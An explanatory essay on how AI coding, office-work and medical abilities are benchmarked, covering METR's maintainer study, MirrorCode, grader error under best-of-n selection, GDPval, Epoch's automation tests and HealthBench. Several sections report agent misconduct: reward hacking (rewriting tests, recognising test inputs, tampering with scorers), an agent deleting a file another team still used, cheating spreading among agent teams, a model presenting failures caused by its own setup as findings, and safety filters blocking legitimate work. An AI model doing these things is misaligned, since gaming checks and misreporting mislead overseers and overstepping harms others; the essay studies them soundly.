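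This design made it unusually easy to train models to code. A computer can restore the same repository thousands of times, let a model attempt the fix in each copy, and run the tests on all the copies at once, so the task is resettable, efficient and rewardable in Karpathy's sense. Nobody has to write an answer key, because the maintainers have already merged a working fix. Tests can also provide a continuous reward, which Lean does not, since a program that passes 900 tests out of 1,000 can score higher than one that passes 500. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which presents tasks in which agents rebuild whole programs, recommends them for training partly because many small checks give a "dense, behavior-driven reward".

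Low noise is the doubtful one of Wei's five conditions. It requires the verdict to follow real quality closely, but the tests from a pull request check only what one programmer thought worth checking at the time of the fix.

### What the maintainers would have rejected

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the most direct study of how closely test results follow quality. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 patches, or code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 issues, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without being told which patches came from people and which from models.

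The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

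The 68% means that even experts on the same project don't fully agree on what is good enough to merge. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. But strictness about finishing touches doesn't explain the AI patches' low scores. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

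Some of the rejected patches hadn't fixed the problem. A patch to the averaging function, for example, might handle an empty list but still crash on a list of only missing values, a case no test covered. Others fixed the issue but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers care about this because they will have to read and modify the code for years, whereas the grader runs it once. As the models improved, their failures became milder. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality.

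The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks that better instructions would probably have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, but they agreed to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the figure of one half is weak evidence about current agents. Still, SWE-bench Verified was one of the main measures of progress in coding at the time, and the study shows that a reader who took a score of 60% to mean that a model could resolve 60% of real issues would have been badly wrong.

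### Where SWE-bench stands now

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified before METR published its results, announcing on 23 February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured the coding ability of the best models. Its two reasons, according to Baker (2026) in *Passing tests are not enough*, were contamination (models had seen the issues and their fixes in training data) and faults in the tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

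METR's maintainers mostly found tests that were too lenient, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that people wrote these issues and pull requests for one another, often after long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one specific change. An agent that fixes the averaging function correctly but words the error message differently may fail the tests.

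In a small METR check of patches that had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only 1 issue out of 27. But even rare faults in the tests matter more as scores rise. If the tests reject valid fixes on 4 tasks out of 100, those tasks account for few of the failures of a model that scores 40%, but half of the failures of a model that scores 92%. To gain the last few points, a model has to guess what the original programmer did, so a model that saw the original fix during training has an advantage.

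### Rebuilding a program that already exists

Some newer benchmarks avoid arguments about the right answer by using an existing program as the specification. Meta released one, ProgramBench, in May 2026. Epoch AI developed another, MirrorCode, with METR and describes it in *MirrorCode*. The agent gets a working program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation and some example tests. Without internet access, it has to write a new program whose output matches the original's character for character on hundreds or thousands of tests.

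Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, because otherwise an agent could store the right answer to every test in a table. It also runs the finished program on a separate machine that has no copy of the original program, so the new one can't call it. When the researchers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one they failed involved a rarely used command for editing dates. The benchmark requires a perfect score, so this strictly counts as a failure.

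The human patches in METR's study changed about 17 lines on average. AI models were producing many unacceptable small fixes not long before they could rebuild a program a thousand times larger. The most likely explanation is that the large task had an exact specification. The agent could run the original program whenever it was unsure what to do, compare outputs, and keep working until they matched. No one has written down in full what a maintainer considers a good fix, so the models writing small fixes had nothing similar to check against.

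This comparison is imperfect, partly because Opus 4.7 is newer than any model in METR's study. It had probably seen gotree's public code in training, although Epoch AI points out that models also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of remembering. No maintainer read the new gotree, and one might have rejected it for the same reasons that METR's maintainers rejected working patches, since a program can match another's output perfectly and still have messy code.

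Size still mattered within MirrorCode. Opus 4.7 had the top score at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. MirrorCode, as quoted by Import AI (2026), says that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs. Companies have since released stronger models. Large programs are therefore harder than small ones, but a task's size is a worse guide to whether an agent will succeed than whether the result is specified exactly.

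For most software, nobody has written down everything the program should do. People usually commission a program because nothing yet does what they want, and they discover some of what they want only when they see it running. Suppose a company asks for a tool that saves reports to a project folder, and nobody mentions that it must never overwrite files anywhere else. A hidden test for this would penalise an agent for breaking a rule it was never given, but without the test a dangerous tool would pass. If the company stated every rule of this kind, the agent would only have to follow instructions, and whoever wrote the list would have done a good part of an engineer's job. Much of the work of building the evaluation is deciding what to ask for, as it is with the open problems in FrontierMath.

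### Choosing the attempt with the best score

Because AI attempts are cheap, developers often generate many and keep the one with the highest score. With a perfect grader, this can only help. With an imperfect grader, how much it helps depends on the kind of errors the grader makes.

Suppose each attempt has a true quality drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader's score is that quality plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should be about √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55.

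The winning attempt is usually worse than its score. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The winner's expected quality is therefore only about 1.77, and the rest of its score is grading error in its favor. A perfect grader would have picked an attempt with an expected quality of 2.51. But a single random attempt has an expected quality of 0, so choosing by an imperfect score is still clearly worthwhile here.

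This changes if the grader occasionally makes a very large error. Suppose 1 attempt in 100, regardless of quality, triggers a grader bug that adds 10 points. Any attempt that triggers the bug will almost certainly beat all those that don't. The table gives the expected true quality of the winner.

| Number of attempts | Perfect grader | Ordinary errors | Ordinary errors and a 1-in-100 bug |
|---|---|---|---|
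| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.06 |

With the bug, 100 attempts give a worse result than 10, because 10 attempts will probably not trigger it. Even 1,000 attempts are barely better than 10. Errors are called heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as in the Cauchy distribution. If the grader's errors follow that distribution, the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 100 attempts falls to about 0.06, so choosing by score loses nearly all its benefit even though the winning score is very high.

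The calculation assumes that attempts trigger the bug by accident. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a model that stumbles on a bug once will learn to look for it. The calculation also assumes that attempts that exploit the bug are otherwise as good as the rest, but real reward hacks are often worse than honest attempts. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests or make its program recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers.

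### How often agents cheat

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

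Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A grader that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks.

The exact ranking of the best models is uncertain because each figure is based on few runs. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. But neither point could plausibly explain a difference between 1% and 60%, so the tracker is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating.

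Even a low rate of cheating matters when somebody makes many attempts and keeps the best. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of its attempts at a task, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts is 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. If a cheat scores higher than all the honest attempts, it is the one that gets kept.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A company that runs agents in teams therefore can't assume that they will cheat as rarely as a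 single agent does in a test.

### After the code is accepted

Even honest code that maintainers accept is useful only if it ends up in software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they took up three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The researchers compared each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid a control group full of undetected AI users.

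Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (small saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the versions that users install. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so even unlimited code would increase releases by only a limited amount.

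They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry and might have benefited more.

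*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. This measure is clearly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, since an engineer can double the count by cutting each change in half. The study covered 802 developers and found little sign of such splitting. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the typical pull request also became larger. The paper estimates AI's contribution at between a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.09-fold increase, because some of the rise occurred across all developers at the same time and could have had other causes.

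During the study, the volume of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. So "merged" meant something different at the end of the study than at the beginning, and the company's chosen measure did not reflect this.

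Reassuringly, the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. METR judged tests against maintainers' approval, but here approval itself was becoming less strict because code had become easier to produce.

A supporter of the evaluation framing could reasonably cite the shortage of reviewers as evidence, since reviewing is a kind of grading and grading is now the bottleneck. But this kind of grading differs from what Foody described. A company can build an evaluation once and use it on every new model, whereas somebody has to review each new change in light of what the company wants that week.

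### Whether better graders would close the gap

One reply to much of this evidence is that the graders were crude and people can build better ones, as some already are. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This should make it easier to compare models and to test whether warnings in the instructions reduce cheating. But the program can detect only the use of planted loopholes, and an agent might well find others.

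Code quality is harder to evaluate because an expert has to spend time judging it. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this has biased the tests of long software tasks. It calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear or if it is hard to tell whether the goal has been met. Long real-world projects tend to be fuzzy, but benchmark designers leave fuzzy tasks out because they are difficult to grade. Models are also especially good at tasks where they can check whether they have finished, so a benchmark of such tasks will overestimate what they can do on long projects in general. This would explain why MirrorCode and METR's study give such different impressions of how well AI can write software.

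The essay proposes making test tasks out of work that engineers already do. Before starting a task, an engineer saves a copy of the repository and a rough description of what she plans to do. When she finishes, an AI model turns her work into a precise specification and a list of conditions for an AI grader to apply. She then checks the grader's verdicts, or grades an agent's attempt herself. An expert would normally need hours to understand a task well enough to grade it, but she already understands this one because she has just spent days on it.

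This plan is sensible and addresses the right problem, because it would bring fuzzy tasks into benchmarks at a price companies might pay. What it tests depends heavily on which description the agent receives. If the agent gets the precise specification, somebody has already done the fuzzy part of the job, and the test becomes more like MirrorCode. If it gets the rough description, it has to work out what the engineer wanted, and it may make different but equally reasonable choices. The engineer would then have to recognise these choices as good, and people who have just finished a piece of work don't always judge the alternatives fairly. A second engineer could give an independent opinion, but would have to study the task from scratch, which is the expense the proposal was meant to avoid.

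## Office work: from graded assignments to a whole job

Most office work has no equivalent of a test suite. Two good accountants given the same request will hand in different spreadsheets, and no program can check whether either would satisfy the person who made the request. To evaluate this kind of work, somebody has to collect assignments, decide how much of the surrounding job to include, and find people or models that can grade the results.

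### Assignments that experts compare blind

*GDPval* (2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, or 30 for each. OpenAI collected the tasks from people who do such work for a living, all of whom had at least four years' experience and passed a video interview and a background check. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For example, an accountant might get a folder of invoices and a request for a summary that explains any discrepancies.

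The grader is another expert, who compares a person's work with a model's without knowing which is which and picks the better one. This removes the need for an answer key, because people can usually say which of two reports they would rather receive, even if they couldn't have listed beforehand what a good report contains.

The best model in *GDPval* was Claude Opus 4.1, with a win rate of 47.6% against the experts, while GPT-5's was 38.8%. The models lost mostly because they failed to follow instructions, and much less often because of inaccuracies. The top score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard, which uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks, is now 79.9%. OpenAI and Mercor ran their tests separately, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure progress exactly, but models have clearly become much better at assignments like these.

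OpenAI also offers an automated grader for the public tasks. It agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. How well the grader compares with an expert depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the two pieces of work is always better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability q, then two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 71% implies that q is about 0.82, and similar reasoning gives about 0.75 for the automated grader. On these assumptions, a majority vote of five experts would be right about 96% of the time. Asking the automated grader five times would help much less if it kept making the same mistakes. But the experts may want different things from a report, in which case a larger panel would only show how opinion is divided.

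The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a machine-graded version called GDPval-AA. An AI model compares two systems' work on the same task, and the results of many comparisons give each system an Elo rating, as in chess. Under the standard formula, a lead of 400 points means a system should win about ten comparisons for each one it loses. These ratings are useful for choosing between models, and they never saturate, because a better model can always beat the current leader. But they are relative, so even the top-rated system might produce work that no employer would use.

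All these versions simplify the work. GDPval's tasks are precisely specified, allow the model one attempt, and leave out work that depends on tacit knowledge, which people in a job have but have never written down. OpenAI found that models did significantly worse when the request supplied less context, so part of a high score is due to whoever wrote the request. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review of GDPval and two similar benchmarks for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole profession.

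### Why a memo with 90 points can be useless

Mercor used rubrics instead of comparisons for its benchmark APEX. It asked hundreds of experts how they divided their working time. Consultants who had worked at firms such as McKinsey, for instance, estimated the shares they spent on client meetings, online research, analysis and preparing documents. Mercor then asked the experts to write assignments and rubrics to match. Foody told Conversations with Tyler that time was the best available stand-in for economic value, because employers pay for it. By October 2025 GPT-5 scored 64% on APEX. A later benchmark, APEX-Agents, also uses detailed rubrics but places law, consulting and banking assignments in a simulated workspace, where the agent has to find the relevant files and use several programs.

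Foody said that a 30% failure rate would be unacceptable in medicine, but that models were already having a large effect on first drafts in law and consulting. Whether a draft that earns 70% of the points is useful depends on which points it lost. Suppose a company asks for a memo on whether to end its office lease, and an evaluator scores two memos with the following rubric.

| Criterion | Points available | Memo A | Memo B |
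|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a clear recommendation | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| States the rent and length of the lease correctly | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compares the costs of staying and leaving | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Explains the main risks | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Cites a document for each figure | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Is short and easy to read | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gives the correct deadline for notice | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **60** |

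Memo A gives the deadline as 30 April, but the lease requires notice by 31 March. A manager who relies on Memo A will write to the landlord too late and may have to pay for the office for another five years. Memo B is tedious, but it would keep the company from missing the deadline. The rubric wrongly ranks Memo A higher because it adds up points, which lets good prose make up for a wrong date.

Giving the deadline half the points would rank these two memos correctly, but a long document may contain a dozen facts that have to be right, and they can't each get half the points. A grader can instead fail any memo that misses a necessary item. This is closer to how a client would judge it, and it lowers scores sharply. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 90%, but its chance of meeting all seven criteria is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. With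 twenty criteria, the chance is about 12%.

Developers who want to train on the rubric have a reason to prefer adding up points, because a model learns little from a task if every attempt fails. But a model trained that way on the lease rubric could earn 90 points without learning to check the date. Pass-or-fail items prevent this only if the rubric's author knows beforehand which items are necessary.

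### Freelance projects that a client would have to accept

The Remote Labor Index, made by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses a stricter standard. Its tasks are projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. They include animating a product in 3D, transcribing music, coding a video game for the web, and formatting a research paper for publication (Washington Post, 2026). Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system in the original study succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

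That study is about a year old, so its figure is a poor guide to current agents, but it is still useful for comparing evaluations because GPT-5 was also tested on GDPval and APEX. According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-5 earned 64% of the rubric points on Mercor's APEX, won 38.8% of its comparisons with experts on GDPval, and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects in this study. Someone who saw only one of these figures could have concluded, depending on which one, that GPT-5 was about to replace office workers or that it was nearly useless to them.

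The choice of tasks accounts for some of the gap. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to the content and context of the tasks, and a language model of 2025 was better at writing reports than at animating furniture. The graders also set different standards. An unfinished video might earn half the points on a rubric, but a freelance client needs something usable and would have to hire somebody else to complete it. A model can also win a comparison because the expert's version is weak. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failures on the freelance projects involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

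### An organisation tests models on its own work

Epoch AI had the advantage of knowing exactly what its own staff do. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI. The AI failed all of them, though he expected this to change before the end of the decade. Epoch then expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, which use tasks its employees do regularly.

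The October 2026 test had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of the six models tested had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each made one attempt at each task, without human help.

Epoch scored the work with rubrics based on the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

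Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have gotten their points from the easier items. In research design, for example, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text each model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report might well earn rubric points for running the experiment, reporting the failure rate accurately and highlighting the most striking result. But it would still mislead a reader who didn't check the settings, because its main conclusion came from a fault in the set-up.

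The design failures were less serious but harder to describe in a rubric. Epoch gave the models many examples of its charts and asked for a new graphic in the same style. Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into its chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Mantell and Stewart add that models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

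Epoch repeated the test after Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on 17 November that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

These results are among the best evidence on whether AI can do a whole office job, because the people who set the tasks also needed the work. But 11 tasks at one research organisation are weak evidence of how AI would perform in an insurance office or a town hall. Allowing only one attempt is also stricter than ordinary employment, where a new employee can ask what a request means and her manager will probably return her first draft with comments. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they reviewed, so Epoch's staff might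 also score below 100% if somebody marked their first drafts blind.

Epoch also removed one task from the test, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the work. A better measure of automation would be the share of staff time that used to go into tasks Epoch has since handed over to AI.

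That one task also supports the evaluation framing. Epoch knew what an acceptable chart looked like, a model reached that standard, and Epoch started using it for the job. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks, with a much larger economic impact as it does. On this view, the economic effects of AI have lagged behind test scores because when a model does 65% of a task, a person still has to find and fix the rest, and much of the saving comes only when the model's work no longer needs fixing.

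### What disappears when a job becomes a list of assignments

Cowen put a related objection to Foody in their October 2025 conversation. He granted that a model would beat him on a test and might write better podcast questions. But he can combine all these tasks and switch between them, which he thought the models could hardly do at all. Foody agreed that models were weak at tasks that take a person 50 or 100 hours, and at using many tools and dealing with people along the way. He said he would be shocked if they weren't enormously capable at long tasks with many tools within six to twelve months.

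A year later this looks right for software, where Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt a program that would take an engineer weeks. For office work it looks too optimistic, judging by Epoch's first test, which was run almost exactly twelve months after the interview. The difference probably has less to do with how long the work takes than with what someone has decided before it starts. A benchmark assignment comes with a goal and usually the relevant documents, but in a real job, working out the goal and finding the documents is often most of the work.

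Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built its benchmark *DAYJOB* (2026) around this problem. The tasks place an agent in 50 simulated tax practices or client files, with 1,789 documents between them, some of which conflict. In one case, a client called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether completing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Owners can get a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains if they have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told Anna that either date would meet this residence requirement, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027.

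Every statement in the answer that Surge describes was correct, and the agent had compared the two dates Anna asked about. A good accountant would also have warned her that property sales often fall through and that a long delay could cost her the tax break. A rubric can include this warning, as Surge's presumably does, but only because a tax expert looked at the file and noticed what the client had not asked. By then, the expert has done the most difficult part of the task. A model trained on enough such cases might still learn to look for unasked questions in general.

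Dealing with colleagues is even harder to put into an assignment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. The median employee at Anthropic, which must be one of the heaviest users of AI agents, spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The company has also been growing fast, which tends to add meetings regardless of AI. Still, the figures fit the idea that as agents take over the assignments, people spend more time deciding and agreeing on what to assign.

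Existing benchmarks miss much of this. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study that compared agent benchmarks with the full range of human work. GDPval covered the most, with 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. All the benchmarks together covered 85.4% of the skills that jobs require but only 56.5% of the activities people do at work. The other benchmarks combined add less than nine percentage points to GDPval's coverage of activities, so building more benchmarks like them would not close the gap.

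Even evaluations that covered all computer work would leave out much of the labour market. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" a general intelligence, but only under a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

### Making the work easier to check

Hamel Husain, a consultant who has specialised in AI evaluations for three years, thinks people give up on evaluating such work too quickly. The objection he hears most often from companies is that their product is hard to evaluate. In *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026), he argues that this difficulty is usually a sign of bad design, because if developers can't check the output without redoing the work, customers probably can't either.

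One of Husain's examples is an AI data agent that answers questions such as how much net revenue a product brought in last quarter. A bare answer of $4.21 million gives the user nothing to check. His improved version also shows how it defined net revenue, a breakdown by region, the database queries it used, and what it couldn't confirm. In his mock-up, the $0.7 million subtracted for returned goods is only an estimate, because the quarter's returns haven't been loaded yet. A manager can see which part of the number might change, and an evaluator can test each part separately.

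Another client wanted to generate physical education lesson plans for schoolteachers and asked Husain how to evaluate them. He suggested starting from a plan that other schools already use and showing the teacher only what the tool had changed, such as cutting the warm-up from ten minutes to eight to fit a 45-minute class. An evaluator can then check whether the tool chose a suitable original and whether each edit respects the teacher's constraints, instead of grading a whole lesson.

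The hardest case is a tool that reads an injured worker's medical records and drafts an expert report of fifty pages or more. To trust the draft, the doctor would have to reread the whole file, which can take as long as writing the report. Husain's mock-up of the draft includes the kind of error that worries him. The draft states that there is no documented history of lower back treatment before the accident, although the patient's intake form mentions a back strain in 2019. He advised the founder to build a research assistant instead, which lists the relevant facts with links to their source pages and points out contradictions between examinations. The software assembles a report only after the doctor has resolved these contradictions.

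This is good advice, and it supports Wei's point that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing it. But the original tool was meant to form an expert opinion about what caused an injury. The new one finds evidence and leaves much of the opinion to the doctor, so a perfect score on its evaluations would show that it finds evidence well. The lesson planner changed in a similar way, since somebody else has already written most of the lesson. In both cases, the product became easier to evaluate partly because the AI was doing less of the job.

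Husain could fairly answer that customers need a useful product, whether or not it automates a profession. He also says that teams should design for verification before they build evaluations. If he is right, a company should not start by commissioning a large evaluation of fifty-page reports, and the main difficulty is deciding what the software should do.

His method needs something trustworthy to compare the output with, such as an approved definition of revenue or a lesson that teachers already use. Foody conceded in the interview with Cowen that parts of the law have nothing like this. He said the right approach often "exists more in the heads of experts", and that models would "struggle immensely" wherever so much taste is undocumented. He thought the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would be able to stump the best models for a long time.

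Foody's remedy is to pay experts to turn their taste into training data. This can work, but Epoch's cluttered chart suggests that examples alone may not be enough, since Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the house style and still missed what they had in common. Epoch could add a rule against crowded charts, and the next model would probably follow it, but a designer would know to break the rule for the occasional chart that has to be dense because its readers need every number.

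Experts also disagree with each other, which makes their taste harder to write down. Foody said he wants the poets who grade for Mercor to disagree somewhat, because graders in complete agreement would miss good work that departs from the norm. In law, following Anthropic's advice to drop tasks on which experts disagree would remove the cases where a senior lawyer's judgement is worth paying for.

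### Which jobs a benchmark should include

People who agree on how to grade assignments can still disagree about which ones to collect. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from sectors that make up a large part of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, call this a mistake in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that AI's effects are very unevenly spread and will become more so. Many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models, so in their view anyone tracking those models should test them where they will matter most.

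Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 14 specialised suppliers. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. When it launched on 1 November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

These figures look very different from the 79.9% on Mercor's GDPval leaderboard, but they don't show that AI does legal or financial work badly in general. Kan and colleagues are proud of how difficult GDPx is, because it leaves plenty of room to compare future models. A benchmark built to be difficult will contain more of the work that models can't do. GDPx also grades its law and finance tasks as pass or fail by default, and some models lose points because safety filters stop them from attempting tasks in biology,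 cybersecurity or alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish another ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit, and they accept that either ranking could be called correct.

The better choice of occupations depends on who will use the results. A laboratory deciding what to train next, or an investor comparing laboratories, learns more from GDPx, since a new model's advantage will show up on the most difficult and valuable work. A labour ministry would learn very little from GDPx about estate agents or its own clerks, who may lose work to a cheap model that would score close to zero on chip design. GDPval is the better sample for those occupations, although five public tasks per occupation are too few to support a claim about any one occupation. A model that could do 80% of an occupation's tasks would still have only about a one-in-three chance of passing all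 five.

GDPx also relies on a forecast of where AI will be most valuable. If the forecast is wrong, developers who use the benchmark as a target will work on the wrong fields, and they won't be able to tell from their rising scores. GDPval instead treats the work people are paid for today as a reasonable guide to what will be worth automating. That assumption could also fail, because firms may reorganise their work around what AI does well rather than hand over existing assignments one at a time.

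## Medicine: test answers, patients who use a chatbot, and outcomes years later

Medicine looks easier to evaluate than office work because almost everyone agrees on its goals. Patients want to recover and live longer, and researchers can count how many do. But these outcomes take a long time to observe, so most tests of medical AI measure something sooner, such as the quality of the system's answers or the decisions people make after using it.

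### Grading the answers

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote a rubric for each conversation. For example, if a woman writes that her father has collapsed and is breathing strangely, a reply might gain points for telling her to call an ambulance and lose points for starting with a list of possible causes. The Decoder reports that the rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total. GPT-4.1 grades replies against these criteria, and OpenAI found that its grades matched physicians' grades about as often as physicians' grades matched one another.

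HealthBench scores rose quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5. By November 2026 the benchmark had become much less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and reruns medical benchmarks, tested eight models on HealthBench and then dropped it because the models' scores were too close together.

HealthBench Professional, its successor, has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. When it came out, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 inside the product ChatGPT for Clinicians, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The scoring adjusts for length, so the models didn't score higher simply by writing more. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes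 another comparison, in which a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of other physicians on measures including accuracy and communication. OpenAI ran both comparisons on its own products, but they are still strong evidence that current models answer written medical questions very well.

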